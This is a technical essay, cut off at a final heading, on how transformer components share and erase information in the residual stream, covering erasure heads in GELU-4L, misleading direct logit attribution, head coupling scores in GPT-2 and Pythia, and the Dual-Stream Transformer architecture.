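A virtual weight between two components doesn't show whether a layer between them has cancelled the first one's output. Components can only add to the residual stream, so they can remove an earlier output only by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues suspected, based on evidence from weights, that some components do this to free space, and called it memory management. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) mentions neurons that write nearly the negative of what they read, as well as attention heads that attend to the current position and write nearly the negative of what they read there.

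Theorists who build transformers by hand on an additive stream face the same problem. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) studies models that apply the same layers repeatedly, and its constructions have to reset intermediate values to zero so that those values don't disturb the next pass.

### Writing and cancelling

Suppose an early head writes 3u, where u is a unit vector, and another component writes v, a unit vector whose cosine with u is 0.3. The stream now holds 3u + v. A later head that reads along u gets 3 + 0.3 = 3.3. If it then writes −3.3u, the stream becomes v − 0.3u. The stream then has no component along u, so other components can use that direction.

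The erasure also affects any component that reads along v. Before the erasure, such a component got 1.9 instead of the correct 1, because v overlaps with 3u. Afterwards it gets 0.91, because the erasure removed 9% of v's own signal along with the interference.

### One early head and six later ones

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, looked for erasure in GELU-4L, a small model that Neel Nanda trained on 22 billion tokens of web text and Python code. It has four layers of eight heads and a stream of 512 coordinates. To follow an output through the model, they defined the projection ratio

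PR(a, b) = a·b / ‖b‖²

where b is the output of one component and a is the stream at some later point. A ratio of 1 means that the output is fully present, and 0 means that the stream has nothing along its direction. In the example above, with b = 3u, the ratio is 1.1 before the erasure and 0 after it. It starts above 1 because v overlaps with u.

The clearest case was head 2 in the first layer, called L0H2 because layers and heads are numbered from 0. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for its output stayed close to 1 until the end of layer 1. The attention heads in layer 2 then reduced it to 0.12.

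Six of the eight heads in layer 2 wrote output that opposed L0H2's. The ratio of their combined output to L0H2's had a median of −0.907, so they typically removed about 91% of it. But in a quarter of cases they removed less than 70%, and in another quarter they overshot by 13% or more.

These heads erase L0H2's output mostly by responding to it, rather than by writing a fixed vector that happens to oppose it. Janiak and colleagues tested this by subtracting L0H2's output from what the erasing heads read as their values, while leaving it in place for everything else. The ratio after the attention heads in layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12. The ratio still fell in later parts of the model, which suggests that other components erase the output too.

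This is good evidence of erasure but weaker evidence of memory management, which requires something else to use the freed direction. *An adversarial example for direct logit attribution*, an earlier blog post on the same experiments, leaves the question of memory management for future work. L0H2 resembles a head that supplies positional information. Later layers may remove its output to make room, or because it would distort the final prediction. A ratio near 0 doesn't prove that the information is gone, since another component may have copied it to a different direction first. L0H2 was the most striking result of a scan of the whole model, so it is probably not typical.

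### A misleading attribution

Direct logit attribution is a common way to estimate what a component contributes to a prediction. The final stream is a sum of component outputs, so once the scale used in the last normalisation is fixed, each logit is the sum of one contribution per component. Each contribution is the dot product of the component's scaled output with the token's output direction. Researchers often compare two tokens because the difference between their logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities.

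The contributions add up correctly, but each is calculated as if no later component had responded to the output. Suppose the output direction for "bottom" minus the one for "top" has a dot product of 0.5 with u. Ignoring the scale, a head that writes 3u appears to raise "bottom" relative to "top" by 1.5, and a later head that cancels this by writing −3u appears to lower it by 1.5. Each head appears to have a substantial effect when viewed alone, but their combined effect is zero.

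To test this, Janiak and colleagues chose four tokens whose output directions align with what L0H2 writes. They then constructed prompts for which the model correctly ranks those tokens first:

| Prompt | First choice | Second choice | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | bottom | top | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | State | University | 1.89 |
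| The start of a method in a Python class | two underscores | get | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | Church | church | 0.94 |

In each case, direct logit attribution gave L0H2 a significant share of the difference. But replacing the head's input with unrelated text hardly changed its apparent contribution. L0H2 seems to favour "bottom" over "top" whether or not the text mentions a cupboard. Four other heads with large contributions responded strongly to the same replacement.

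This test alone shows only that L0H2's output doesn't depend on the words in the prompt. Such a head could still add a genuine, constant bias toward "bottom". The argument that the contribution is misleading also depends on the evidence that later heads remove it.

The blog post also measured this on ordinary text, using the model's top two predictions at about 30,000 positions. L0H2's contribution had a correlation of −0.702 with that of the erasing heads, counting only the part of their output that depends on L0H2. The slope was −0.613, so on average these heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent effect. The projection ratio gave a higher figure, 91%, but it covers the heads' entire output and only the direction in which L0H2 writes. When everything the erasing heads contribute to the logits was included, the correlation was only −0.159, probably because those heads also do many unrelated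 things.

Janiak and colleagues recommend checking attributions on prompts with different correct answers and combining them with interventions. But interventions have a related problem, because removing a head also stops later layers from erasing its output. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct logit. Removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, because later parts of the model make up the other 0.3. They found such compensation in several model families, though it varied greatly from token to token.

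Some of the compensation for a removed head came from a small set of neurons that normally erase part of the head's output and stop erasing when the head is gone. Possibly 30% came from normalisation alone. Removing a head often shortens the final residual stream vector, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and amplifies what remains.

### Drowning out old outputs

Normalisation also makes exact erasure difficult. Suppose an eraser is tuned for a stream of length 10. It reads 3u as 0.3, multiplies by 10 and writes −3u. At a token where the stream has length 12, it reads 0.25 and writes −2.5u, which leaves 0.5u behind.

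Heimersheim and Turner (2023) suggest in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* that models avoid this difficulty by making new outputs larger, so that old ones matter less. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, they found that the stream's length (its norm) grew by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or almost fivefold in total. An output that was 10% of the stream's length at layer 5 would therefore be about 2% at layer 41.

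The growth seems to be built into the weights. The matrices through which attention heads read values and write outputs grew at about the same rate as the heads' outputs. When Heimersheim and Turner fed random vectors of a fixed size into the feed-forward layers, the outputs of layers 30 to 43 also grew at the expected rate. But these outputs were much larger than those on real text, partly because the random vectors activated about four times as many neurons.

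They call their explanation of why models do this a guess, and there are reasons to doubt it. The stream's growth might gradually fade out old information, but it is too slow to free a direction quickly. At 4.5% per layer, growth would take about 48 layers, the full depth of GPT-2 XL, to reduce an output's share of the stream as much as the attention heads in GELU-4L reduce L0H2's in one layer.

Heimersheim and Turner calculated that outputs perpendicular to the stream would make it grow far less than they observed, so many outputs must point partly along it. Such outputs strengthen some of what is already there, so the outputs that lengthen the stream may not be burying its contents. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes growth as a natural result of adding outputs aligned with the stream, with no need for it to serve a purpose.

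The two accounts are compatible, since a model could erase some outputs and let others fade. In some models from the research group EleutherAI, the norm of the residual stream falls near the end. Heimersheim and Turner suggest that these models may predict the normalisation scale well enough to cancel earlier outputs.

### Evidence from larger models

Janiak and colleagues traced an ordinary head's output to the particular components that erase it, then blocked the connection. Studies from 2025 and 2026 find signs of erasure in much larger models, but none of them does both for an ordinary head.

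Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared each layer's output with the stream it was added to in Llama 3.1 70B. After the first few layers, the outputs of most layers in the first half had a negative cosine similarity with the stream, which they interpret as erasing. Around the middle, the sign changed and layers began to strengthen what was already in the stream. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, found a similar change in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, usually between 55% and 75% of the way through the layers.

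A negative cosine shows that a layer's output points against the stream as a whole, but not which earlier output it removes. Csordás and colleagues also warn that superposition complicates the interpretation. If features overlap, a layer that writes something new can have a negative cosine with the stream by accident.

Neuron weights suggest almost the opposite. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) compared the directions that neurons read and write in 12 models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. In the early and middle layers, many neurons strengthened a direction they read. Neurons that weakened a direction they read were most common in the last few layers. The two methods measure different things, since the earlier one includes attention and uses real text, while this one uses only the weights of single neurons.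 It is still unclear where most erasure happens.

One of Gerstner and Schütze's examples suggests that erasure may also correct interference. A neuron near the end of OLMo-7B sometimes detects a negative component along the direction for "again" in the stream, in texts with no obvious connection to the word, and pushes that component back towards zero. They suggest that unrelated features had overlapped with that direction.

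The clearest case of writing and cancelling in large models involves massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026). In Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers, the feed-forward part of the second layer writes these values, and the feed-forward part of the second-to-last layer adds values of about the same size with the opposite sign. The layers in between typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to those coordinates.

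This shows that large models can cancel an early output accurately. It is a poor example of freeing space, though, because the values stay in the stream for nearly the whole depth of the model. They may also be unusually easy to cancel. Massive activations dominate the normalisation at their tokens and make the normalised vector nearly constant, so what a late layer has to remove is predictable. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) reports cases in hybrid linear attention models where one layer writes a large value and a nearby layer cancels it.

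### What separate coordinates would change

If each component appended its output, as in the disentangled transformer, components could not erase earlier outputs and would not need to make room. L0H2's output would stay in its own coordinates, where a researcher could read it at any later depth. The output matrix would also have separate weights for each component's coordinates, so those weights could be zero for a head whose output only later layers use. In GELU-4L, the output matrix instead applies the same output directions to everything in the stream.

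Direct logit attribution could still be misleading. Training might not set the unneeded output weights to zero, and a later head could learn to cancel their effect on the logits by writing to its own coordinates. One head can also raise a token's logit while another lowers it, even when neither is cancelling unneeded output. The method would still ignore a head's effects through later components, and removing a head would still change the scale of the final normalisation.

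Appending is also an expensive way to avoid the problem if the lack of a delete operation does little harm. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Delta Learning*, tested this by building deletion into the update:

x_new = x + β(t − k·x)k

Here k is a unit vector along the layer's output, t is a target value and β controls the step size. With β = 1, the layer replaces the stream's component along k with t. It reads the stream before normalisation, so it doesn't have to estimate the scale.

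In models the size of GPT-2 small, adding the erasing step reduced the loss from an ordinary transformer's 2.8543 nats to 2.8482. A version with the same extra parts but no erasure reached 2.8608, so the erasing itself helped. But the improvement was only 0.006 nats, based on one training run of each model, and training was 12% slower. In a model almost three times as large, the improvement was 0.0014 nats. Ordinary transformers seem to predict text almost as well without a delete operation.

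Another approach, described in *Attention Residuals* (Kimi Team, 2026), gives each layer a weighted combination of earlier outputs as its input, with weights that the model learns to compute. An old output can receive little weight in one layer and still be available to others. In a model with 48 billion parameters, the Kimi Team reports more uniform output sizes across depth and better results on every task it tested. According to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026), the later model Kimi K3 uses a more efficient version that groups its 93 layers into eight blocks, so each layer's input combines at most nine sources. Outputs within a block are still added together, and each layer's weighted sources are still summed in one set of 7,168 coordinates, where they can overlap as before.

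## How attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia share the stream

An ordinary transformer could learn to write each head's output in directions read only by the later heads that need it. GPT-2 small can't do this completely because it has 144 heads, and 12 heads writing in all their directions would fill its stream. But training could still reduce the overlap between heads that don't use each other's output.

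Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, looked for such patterns in the weights of seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families.

### The coupling coefficient

The coupling coefficient reduces RW, the virtual weights between a component that writes with W and a later one that reads with R, to a single number:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. For two attention heads, C is the "composition score" that Elhage and colleagues used on a few heads in small models. Wang computes three scores for every possible pair, because the later head can use the earlier one's output in its keys, queries or values.

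The square of C is a weighted average of squared cosines:

C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

The reader's input directions are perpendicular to each other, and pₖ is the share of the reader's total squared strength that belongs to direction k. Similarly, qₗ is the share of the writer's total squared strength that belongs to its output direction l, and θₖₗ is the angle between input direction k and output direction l.

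If the two sets of directions are randomly oriented relative to each other, the expected value of C² is exactly 1/d, where d is the stream width. In GPT-2 small that is 0.0013, which corresponds to a C of about 0.036. If the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes, C is 0. If it reads exactly the 64 directions the earlier head writes to, all with equal strength, C² is 1/64, twelve times the chance value. C reaches 1 only if both components use the same single direction.

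Wang then expresses each score as a distance from chance:

z = (C² − 1/d)/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of C² under random rotations that leave the strengths unchanged. This test is very sensitive. For one pair of heads that Wang examines in GPT-2 small, complete separation would give z = −36, so σ is only about 3% of the chance value. A z of −2 would mean that this pair's C² was about 6% below chance.

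### Learned avoidance

Wang counts a pair as above chance if z is at least 2 and as below chance, or "avoidant", if z is −2 or less. The table gives the percentage of head pairs above and below chance:

| Model | Stream width | Keys, above / below | Queries, above / below | Values, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, random weights | 768 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 | 2 / 2 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
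| GPT-2 medium | 1,024 | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| Pythia-160m | 768 | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 4,096 | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

Almost nine in ten pairs in GPT-2 small differ from chance, while only a few percent do in a model with random weights, as chance predicts. So training produces both the strong couplings and the avoidance.

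Avoidant pairs, which score below chance, mostly appear later in training than pairs that score above chance. After 1,000 of Pythia-160m's 143,000 training steps, 61% of key pairs and 73% of query pairs were above chance and none were below, while 7% of value pairs were already below. By step 4,000, the avoidant share had risen to 17% for keys and 45% for values, and it ended at 27% and 63%. Pythia-2.8B followed the same order more slowly, with no avoidant value pairs at step 1,000, 9% at step 4,000 and 50% at the end. One explanation is that heads first concentrate on the same few directions, which raises nearly all the scores, and specialise only later.

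This looks like a modest, partial version of what separated-channel models do by design. The median avoidant value pair in GPT-2 small has a z of −10. If the σ in Wang's example is typical, that pair's C² is about 28% below chance, whereas complete separation would put it 100% below. The value pairs above chance have a median z of 15, which with the same σ is about 42% above. These pairs are fewer, but they would still offset more than half of the average reduction. Training seems to change which heads overlap much more than it changes the total overlap.

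Avoidance also does not prove that training penalises interference. When a head reads from the stream, its squared couplings with any full set of perpendicular directions add up to 1, so if it reads some directions more strongly, it must read others less. Heads that specialise would therefore couple less than chance with many other heads even if overlap did no harm.

The comparison between models gives some support to the idea that a lack of room matters. In both families, wider models have a lower avoidant share for keys and queries. The share for values also falls with width, except between the two largest Pythia models, where it is level. We would expect this pattern if a wider stream left less reason to separate outputs. Most of the wider models also have more layers and heads, which could be the cause instead. But Pythia-2.8B and Pythia-6.9B have the same number of layers and heads,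 and the avoidant share still falls from 14% to 4% for keys and from 12% to 10% for queries.

Wang does not explain why avoidance is most common for values. Elhage and colleagues had already noticed that heads in their small models rarely used each other's output in their values. Interference may also do more harm in values, because a head copies whatever they contain, while the softmax can suppress small unwanted signals in queries and keys.

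Feed-forward neurons show no comparable separation. GPT-2 small has 623 million pairs of an earlier neuron's output direction and a later neuron's input direction. For nearly all of them, the cosines are spread as widely as those of random directions, to within 3%. But a few neurons have strong direct connections. The cosine is at least 0.2 in absolute value for 140,927 pairs, whereas random directions would give about 14. For the 2,066 pairs at 0.5 or more, the median absolute correlation between the two neurons' activity on ordinary text is 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs.

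### Possible channels and actual use

All these scores describe only what the weights make possible. Two heads can have a high C even if the earlier one seldom writes along the directions they share, or the later one seldom attends to the positions where the earlier one does. A layer between them may also erase the earlier head's output. Because C ignores signs, a head that cancels an earlier output gets the same score as one that passes it on.

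Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, compared a similar weight-based score with the heads' outputs on real text. For each pair of heads, they measured whether the sizes of their outputs rise and fall together from token to token, after removing the effect of the stream's overall length. Across all pairs, the correlation between this measure and the weight-based score was −0.03 in GPT-2 small and 0.00 in Pythia-160m. The correlation was higher within some parts of the network, up to 0.20 in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 small and 0.40 in the earliest third of Pythia-160m.

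That is weak evidence against the weight-based scores, because a head can use another head's output without the sizes of their outputs varying together, and the sizes can also vary together because both heads respond to the same words.

Removing heads is a better test. Wang linked pairs of heads in GPT-2 small whose scores were exceptional even among trained pairs at the same distance, then grouped the heads with a standard clustering algorithm. One group of 30 contained all five of the model's main induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. To measure this ability, Wang gave the model 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The average loss fell from 12.6 nats on the first half to 0.2 on the copy, a gain of 12.4 nats. Freezing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of this gain. Freezing 30 other heads from the same layers typically removed 1.9%,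 and freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%.

The grouping used only weights, so strong couplings seem to identify heads that work together, at least for copying. The result is less specific in larger models. The corresponding group in Pythia-2.8B has 443 of the model's 1,024 heads.

### Deleting two directions

Wang also asked which directions of the stream matter most for copying. The method adds up the coupling of every head with each direction, along with that of the token vectors, the output matrix and any position vectors. It keeps the ten perpendicular directions with the highest totals. From these it selects the two that carry the most information about position relative to information about tokens, because induction depends on position. Wang then removed these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the output:

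| Model | Copying gain removed | Rise in loss on ordinary text (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 |

Removing two random directions reduced the gain by at most 3% and raised the loss on ordinary text by at most 0.2 nats. Wang left GPT-Neo out of the comparison because removing random directions destroyed most of its copying too.

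The two directions are clearly important, but not only for copying. Even the smallest rise in loss, 1.3 nats, cuts the typical probability of the right token by 73%. The Pythia models can hardly predict text after the deletion, since guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats. Wang points out that the GPT-2 models' loss on the first half of the copying test barely changes, by at most 1.1 nats, but that half consists of random tokens, which no model can predict, so it would not reveal damage to other abilities.

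Freezing the group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small removed slightly more of the copying gain than deleting the two directions did, but raised the loss on ordinary text by only 0.5 nats, a third as much. This suggests that many heads outside the group use the same directions. The two interventions aren't quite comparable, though, because freezing a head keeps its average output in place, while deleting a direction also removes any constant signal that later layers have adapted to.

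Heads can share a direction without interfering with one another. Many heads need a token's position, for example, and a single signal can supply it to all of them. Even if position had its own coordinates, as it does in the disentangled transformer, deleting them would damage every head that reads them. The experiment therefore shows that many heads use the shared directions, but it doesn't measure how much the heads interfere with one another.

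### Channels of one or two dimensions

A head that can write in 64 directions may need very few of them to send a particular message. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, studied a circuit in GPT-2 small that Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced. It completes sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three kinds of heads take part:

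- A duplicate-token head detects that "John" has appeared before.
- Inhibition heads use this information to tell a later head which name to avoid.
- A mover head attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output.

Merullo and colleagues used singular value decomposition to split each head's matrix into a sum of 64 components, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. They computed each component's composition score separately. One component of the inhibition head L8H6 had a score with the mover head L9H9 five standard deviations above the average for L8H6's components. The other inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. The duplicate-token head L3H0 sends its signal to the inhibition heads through two components.

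Interventions confirmed that these components matter. The mover head normally gives "Mary" about 0.7 more attention than the first "John". When Merullo and colleagues kept only the best-matching component of each inhibition head, the difference was still about 0.3. When they kept only each head's strongest component, it fell to 0.04. They also replaced an inhibition head's output with a multiple of its one important direction. The sign of the multiple determined whether the mover head avoided the first or second name in the sentence, regardless of what the names were.

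Such narrow channels make the stream less crowded than a count of possible directions suggests. If each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small used only two directions, together they would need 288 of the stream's 768 dimensions. But some messages between heads take more than two directions. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component between L4H11, a head that attends to the preceding token, and an induction head that uses its output in its keys. Those keys have to identify the preceding token, and one or two numbers are probably too few to distinguish 50,000 tokens.

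### How informative whole-matrix scores are

Merullo and colleagues turned to single components because scores for whole heads were too noisy to use. Heads they knew to communicate did not reliably score higher than random ones. Wang used the same score for whole heads and found that L4H11 had the strongest key coupling with every induction head, as expected.

The two findings can be reconciled. If one of a head's 64 equally strong components has 30 times the chance value of C² with a later head, and the other 63 are exactly at chance, the average for the whole head is only 1.45 times chance. With the σ of Wang's example, this gives a z of about 16, which is very strong evidence against a random arrangement. But the median z for above-chance query pairs in GPT-2 small is 18, so this pair would look ordinary among trained pairs. Whole-head scores should therefore work best when a message takes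 up many directions, as with L4H11 and the induction heads, and worst for one-dimensional signals like those from the inhibition heads.

Results from a third group fit this explanation. In *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) ranked all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small and measured how well the ranking picked out 36 heads with known roles, using the area under the precision–recall curve. A random ranking would score roughly 0.25. The composition score reached 0.352 for keys but only 0.227 for queries and 0.215 for values. It also did best on keys in the two other small models they tested.

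Yamagiwa and colleagues propose a different measure, which gives equal weight to every direction a head can use. It averaged 0.395 across keys, queries and values, against 0.265 for the composition score. They argue that the composition score depends too much on a few strong directions. This can matter because the inhibition heads' important component was not their strongest. However, the known roles come mainly from the sentence-completion task with two names, so pairs that this test counts as mistakes may communicate on other kinds of text.

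The same averaging can hide strong channels in the census. If 63 of a head's 64 components are 35% below chance with a later head and the other is at ten times chance, the pair as a whole is 20% below chance. Wang would class the pair as avoidant, although it has a strong channel.

### When a list outgrows its space

Merullo and colleagues then tested what happens when a narrow channel has to carry more information. In their "laundry list" task, a prompt names several objects to buy, then repeats all but one of them in a different order, and the model has to supply the missing one. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20 objects. GPT-2 small became much less accurate as the lists grew, and it tended to choose the last object whether or not that was the right answer.

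The inhibition heads are also active in this task, where they mark the objects already repeated. To see how their signal selects an object, Merullo and colleagues set the important components of three inhibition heads to fixed values and recorded which object the mover head attended to most. They tried every combination of 21 values per component, or 9,261 points in a three-dimensional space. With short lists, the space divided into neat regions, one for each position in the list. Each added object introduced a new wedge-shaped region and shrank the others, and at around 9 or 10 objects the regions became small and began to break up.

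A simplified calculation shows why space runs out. Suppose the signal is a single number s and object i has the number kᵢ in its key. The signal then changes the object's attention score by s × kᵢ. A large positive s favours the object with the highest kᵢ, and a large negative s favours the one with the lowest, so the objects in between are hard to select. Merullo and colleagues saw this when they varied only one component. Attention mostly moved to the first or the last object.

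With two numbers, the keys can lie evenly around a circle and the signal can point at any of them. The correct object's score then exceeds its neighbours' by an amount proportional to 1 − cos(360°/N) for N objects, which is 1.5 for three objects and 0.19 for ten. If the signal multiplies these differences by 4, the correct object gets about 400 times as much attention as each neighbour in a list of three, but only about twice as much in a list of ten. A third dimension lets the keys lie farther apart but doesn't remove the problem.

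Merullo and colleagues also set the three components to a region that suited the position of the correct answer. With three objects, accuracy rose from 64% to 86%. With eight, it rose to about 51%, roughly what the unmodified model achieves with four. The method requires knowing where the answer is, so it is a test of the mechanism and not a practical remedy.

The results also show that lack of space is only part of the difficulty. The unmodified model got 36% of prompts with three objects wrong, even though three objects fit easily into the space. Most of the errors that the intervention corrected in these prompts must have come from inhibition heads that sent the wrong signal. With eight objects, a well-chosen signal still failed about half the time, so the limit there lies in how well the mover head can distinguish the regions, or in something later in the network.

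This crowding differs from the overlap between components that separated-channel models prevent. It occurs in the list task even if no other component interferes, because many values of one variable, an object's position, have to share a few dimensions. If each inhibition head appended its output to the stream instead of adding it, the mover head would still receive the same three numbers and have the same trouble with ten objects.

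Tracr and the disentangled transformer also avoid this second problem, but only because they use a separate coordinate for every possible position. That choice is independent of whether layers add or append their outputs. By contrast, the layers of the compressed Tracr model that sorted lists wrote to a shared stream, and the model seemed to replace the one-hot encoding of position with a single number.

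Larger models lose accuracy more slowly on the list task, and Pythia-6.9B does well up to about ten objects. Merullo and colleagues don't know whether it uses a different mechanism or the same one with more capacity. It is also unclear why GPT-2 small uses such a narrow code. Each inhibition head can write in 64 directions, so the width of the stream doesn't force it to rely on one.

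## The Dual-Stream Transformer: separate streams for attention and feed-forward layers

Training leaves the attention heads in GPT-2 and Pythia only partly separated. The Dual-Stream Transformer, which Clayton Kerce and Alexis Fox introduced in March 2026, builds some separation into the architecture. It divides the residual stream into two vectors, one for the output of attention heads and one for that of feed-forward layers. It can also restrict how heads exchange information. Each vector is as wide as an ordinary stream, so the model avoids the growth in width that makes the disentangled transformer impractical.

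### Two vectors in place of one

At each position, the full stream is the sum of a token stream xₜ and a context stream xₑ:

x = xₜ + xₑ

The token stream starts as the token's vector, and the context stream starts at zero. In each layer, the attention heads write to xₜ, and then the feed-forward layer writes to xₑ:

xₜ ← xₜ + Attn(queries and keys from x, values from xₜ)

xₑ ← xₑ + MLP(x)

After the last layer, the output matrix reads x. The model divides the coordinates into one block per head, and the layers normalise each block separately before they read it. A large value in one block therefore doesn't shrink the values read from the other blocks, whereas in an ordinary transformer it would.

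*Interpretable-by-Design Transformers via Architectural Stream Independence* (Kerce and Fox, 2026) focuses on a stricter variant with a frozen token stream. In this variant, xₜ keeps the original token vector at every layer, although the token vectors are still trained. Values come only from xₜ, so a head can copy the words of the text but nothing that earlier layers computed. Attention heads and feed-forward layers both write to xₑ, so their outputs are no longer kept separate.

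Apart from the block-wise normalisation, the only real difference between the dual-stream model and an ordinary transformer is that values come from xₜ alone. If every component read the sum x, the model would compute exactly what an ordinary transformer computes, because adding a vector to either part of a sum has the same effect on the sum. Researchers can also track attention and feed-forward outputs separately in any transformer, by recording each output as a component writes it and adding up each kind.

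That difference protects the values from some interference. Suppose the heads have written 2u to xₜ and a feed-forward layer has written v to xₑ, where u and v are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.3. A head that reads its values along u gets 2, while a query, key or neuron that reads along u gets 2.3, as it would from a single stream. Values are probably the best thing to protect, because heads copy any interference in them.

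Outputs within each stream still overlap. The standard version of the model has 512 coordinates per stream and six layers, each with eight heads of 64 coordinates and 2,048 neurons. Its 48 heads can write to the token stream in 3,072 directions, or six per coordinate. Its 12,288 neurons can each write to the context stream in one direction, which makes 24 per coordinate. Values are computed from the token stream alone, so they read a vector with six output directions per coordinate instead of 30, while queries, keys, neurons and the output matrix read both streams and all 30 directions.

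The restriction on values also limits what attention heads can copy. Suppose a feed-forward layer responds to "Eiffel Tower" by writing "Paris". In an ordinary transformer, a later head can copy "Paris" to any later position that needs it. In the dual-stream model, the head can use "Paris" to decide where to attend, but it can copy only what the token stream holds, which comes from the words "Eiffel" and "Tower" and the text before them. A feed-forward layer at the new position then has to retrieve the city again.

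The token stream is easier to analyse because, for fixed attention patterns and normalisation, it is a linear combination of token vectors, as in a transformer without feed-forward layers.

### Four levels of mixing between heads

In an ordinary transformer, a head can read its values from every coordinate and write to every coordinate. The dual-stream model can restrict this with four types of matrix. The table shows how many weights each type needs, first for two heads with two coordinates each and then for the standard model:

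| Mixing | What the matrix can do | Weights, 2 heads of 2 | Weights, 8 heads of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Pass each block on unchanged | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | Transform each block, with no exchange between blocks | 8 | 32,768 |
| Kronecker | Add whole blocks together, with one weight per pair of blocks | 4 | 64 |
| Dense | Combine any coordinates | 16 | 262,144 |

For example, if two blocks contain (1, 2) and (3, 4), a Kronecker matrix can replace the first with (1, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 4) = (2.5, 4). It must use the same weight, here 0.5, for both coordinates of a block.

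Kronecker mixing doesn't include independent mixing, although "The Dual-Stream Transformer" presents its four types of mixing as a hierarchy in which each includes the one before. An independent matrix can swap two coordinates within a block, which a Kronecker matrix can't do. Independent mixing doesn't include Kronecker mixing either, because it can't copy one block into another.

Kronecker mixing is appealing because a person can read the whole matrix. In a model with six heads, the weights were close to 1 in the first layers and reached about 3.5 in the last ones, and one block exchanged information with many others. Like other virtual weights, though, these numbers show which connections are possible rather than which ones the model uses.

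Even independent mixing leaves a lot of overlap. The queries and keys stay dense, so every head can use all 512 coordinates to compute its attention weights. Heads with the same number also share a block across all six layers, so each block of 64 coordinates receives 384 output directions, again six per coordinate. Transformer Programs avoid this sharing by giving every head in every layer its own coordinates.

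### The cost in prediction

The designers compared several types of mixing in models with 29 million parameters, trained on teaching materials for schoolchildren:

| Mixing in attention | Mixing in feed-forward layers | Validation loss (nats) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker | Dense | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent | Dense | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Independent | Independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

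The percentage increases in loss look small because loss is logarithmic. Increases of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.20 nats lower the typical probability the model gives the correct token by about 6%, 8% and 18%.

Kronecker mixing did slightly better than independent mixing, by 0.02 nats, even though it uses about 1/500 as many weights per matrix. Heads seem to benefit more from exchanging information than from freely transforming their own block, but such a small difference is weak evidence.

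All four models in the table, including the one with dense mixing, have a frozen token stream, so the increases measure only the effect of restricting mixing, not the effect of using two streams. In a separate comparison, a single-stream model had a loss of 2.58 nats, and the two dual-stream modes had losses of 2.67 and 2.66. Using two streams therefore raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.09 nats, more than Kronecker mixing did. If the two increases are additive, the version that the designers recommend for most purposes, with a frozen stream and Kronecker mixing, would have a loss about 0.14 to 0.15 nats higher than an ordinary transformer's. That is an increase of more than 5%, about twice the 2.5% they emphasise.

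Kerce and Fox found that freezing the token stream raised the loss less in models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An ordinary transformer had a loss of 1.811 nats. Freezing the token stream raised it by 0.03, and adding independent mixing in attention brought the total increase to 0.09. With independent mixing in the feed-forward layers too, the increase was 0.29 nats, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by a quarter. This last model had 13.4 million parameters, compared with 22.2 million for the ordinary one, so the smaller size may explain part of the gap.

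*Delta Slot-Stack 236M* (2026) reports a similar increase in loss, 0.07 nats, in a 48-million-parameter test of a hobbyist's model that gives each attention layer its own vector.

These performance losses may not carry over to large language models. Children's stories and school texts require relatively little factual knowledge, so preventing heads from copying what a feed-forward layer has retrieved may do little harm there. It could do more harm in a model that has to combine many facts. But a wider or deeper model might work around the restriction more easily, for instance by repeating the retrieval at the new position.

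### Removing streams and sharpening attention

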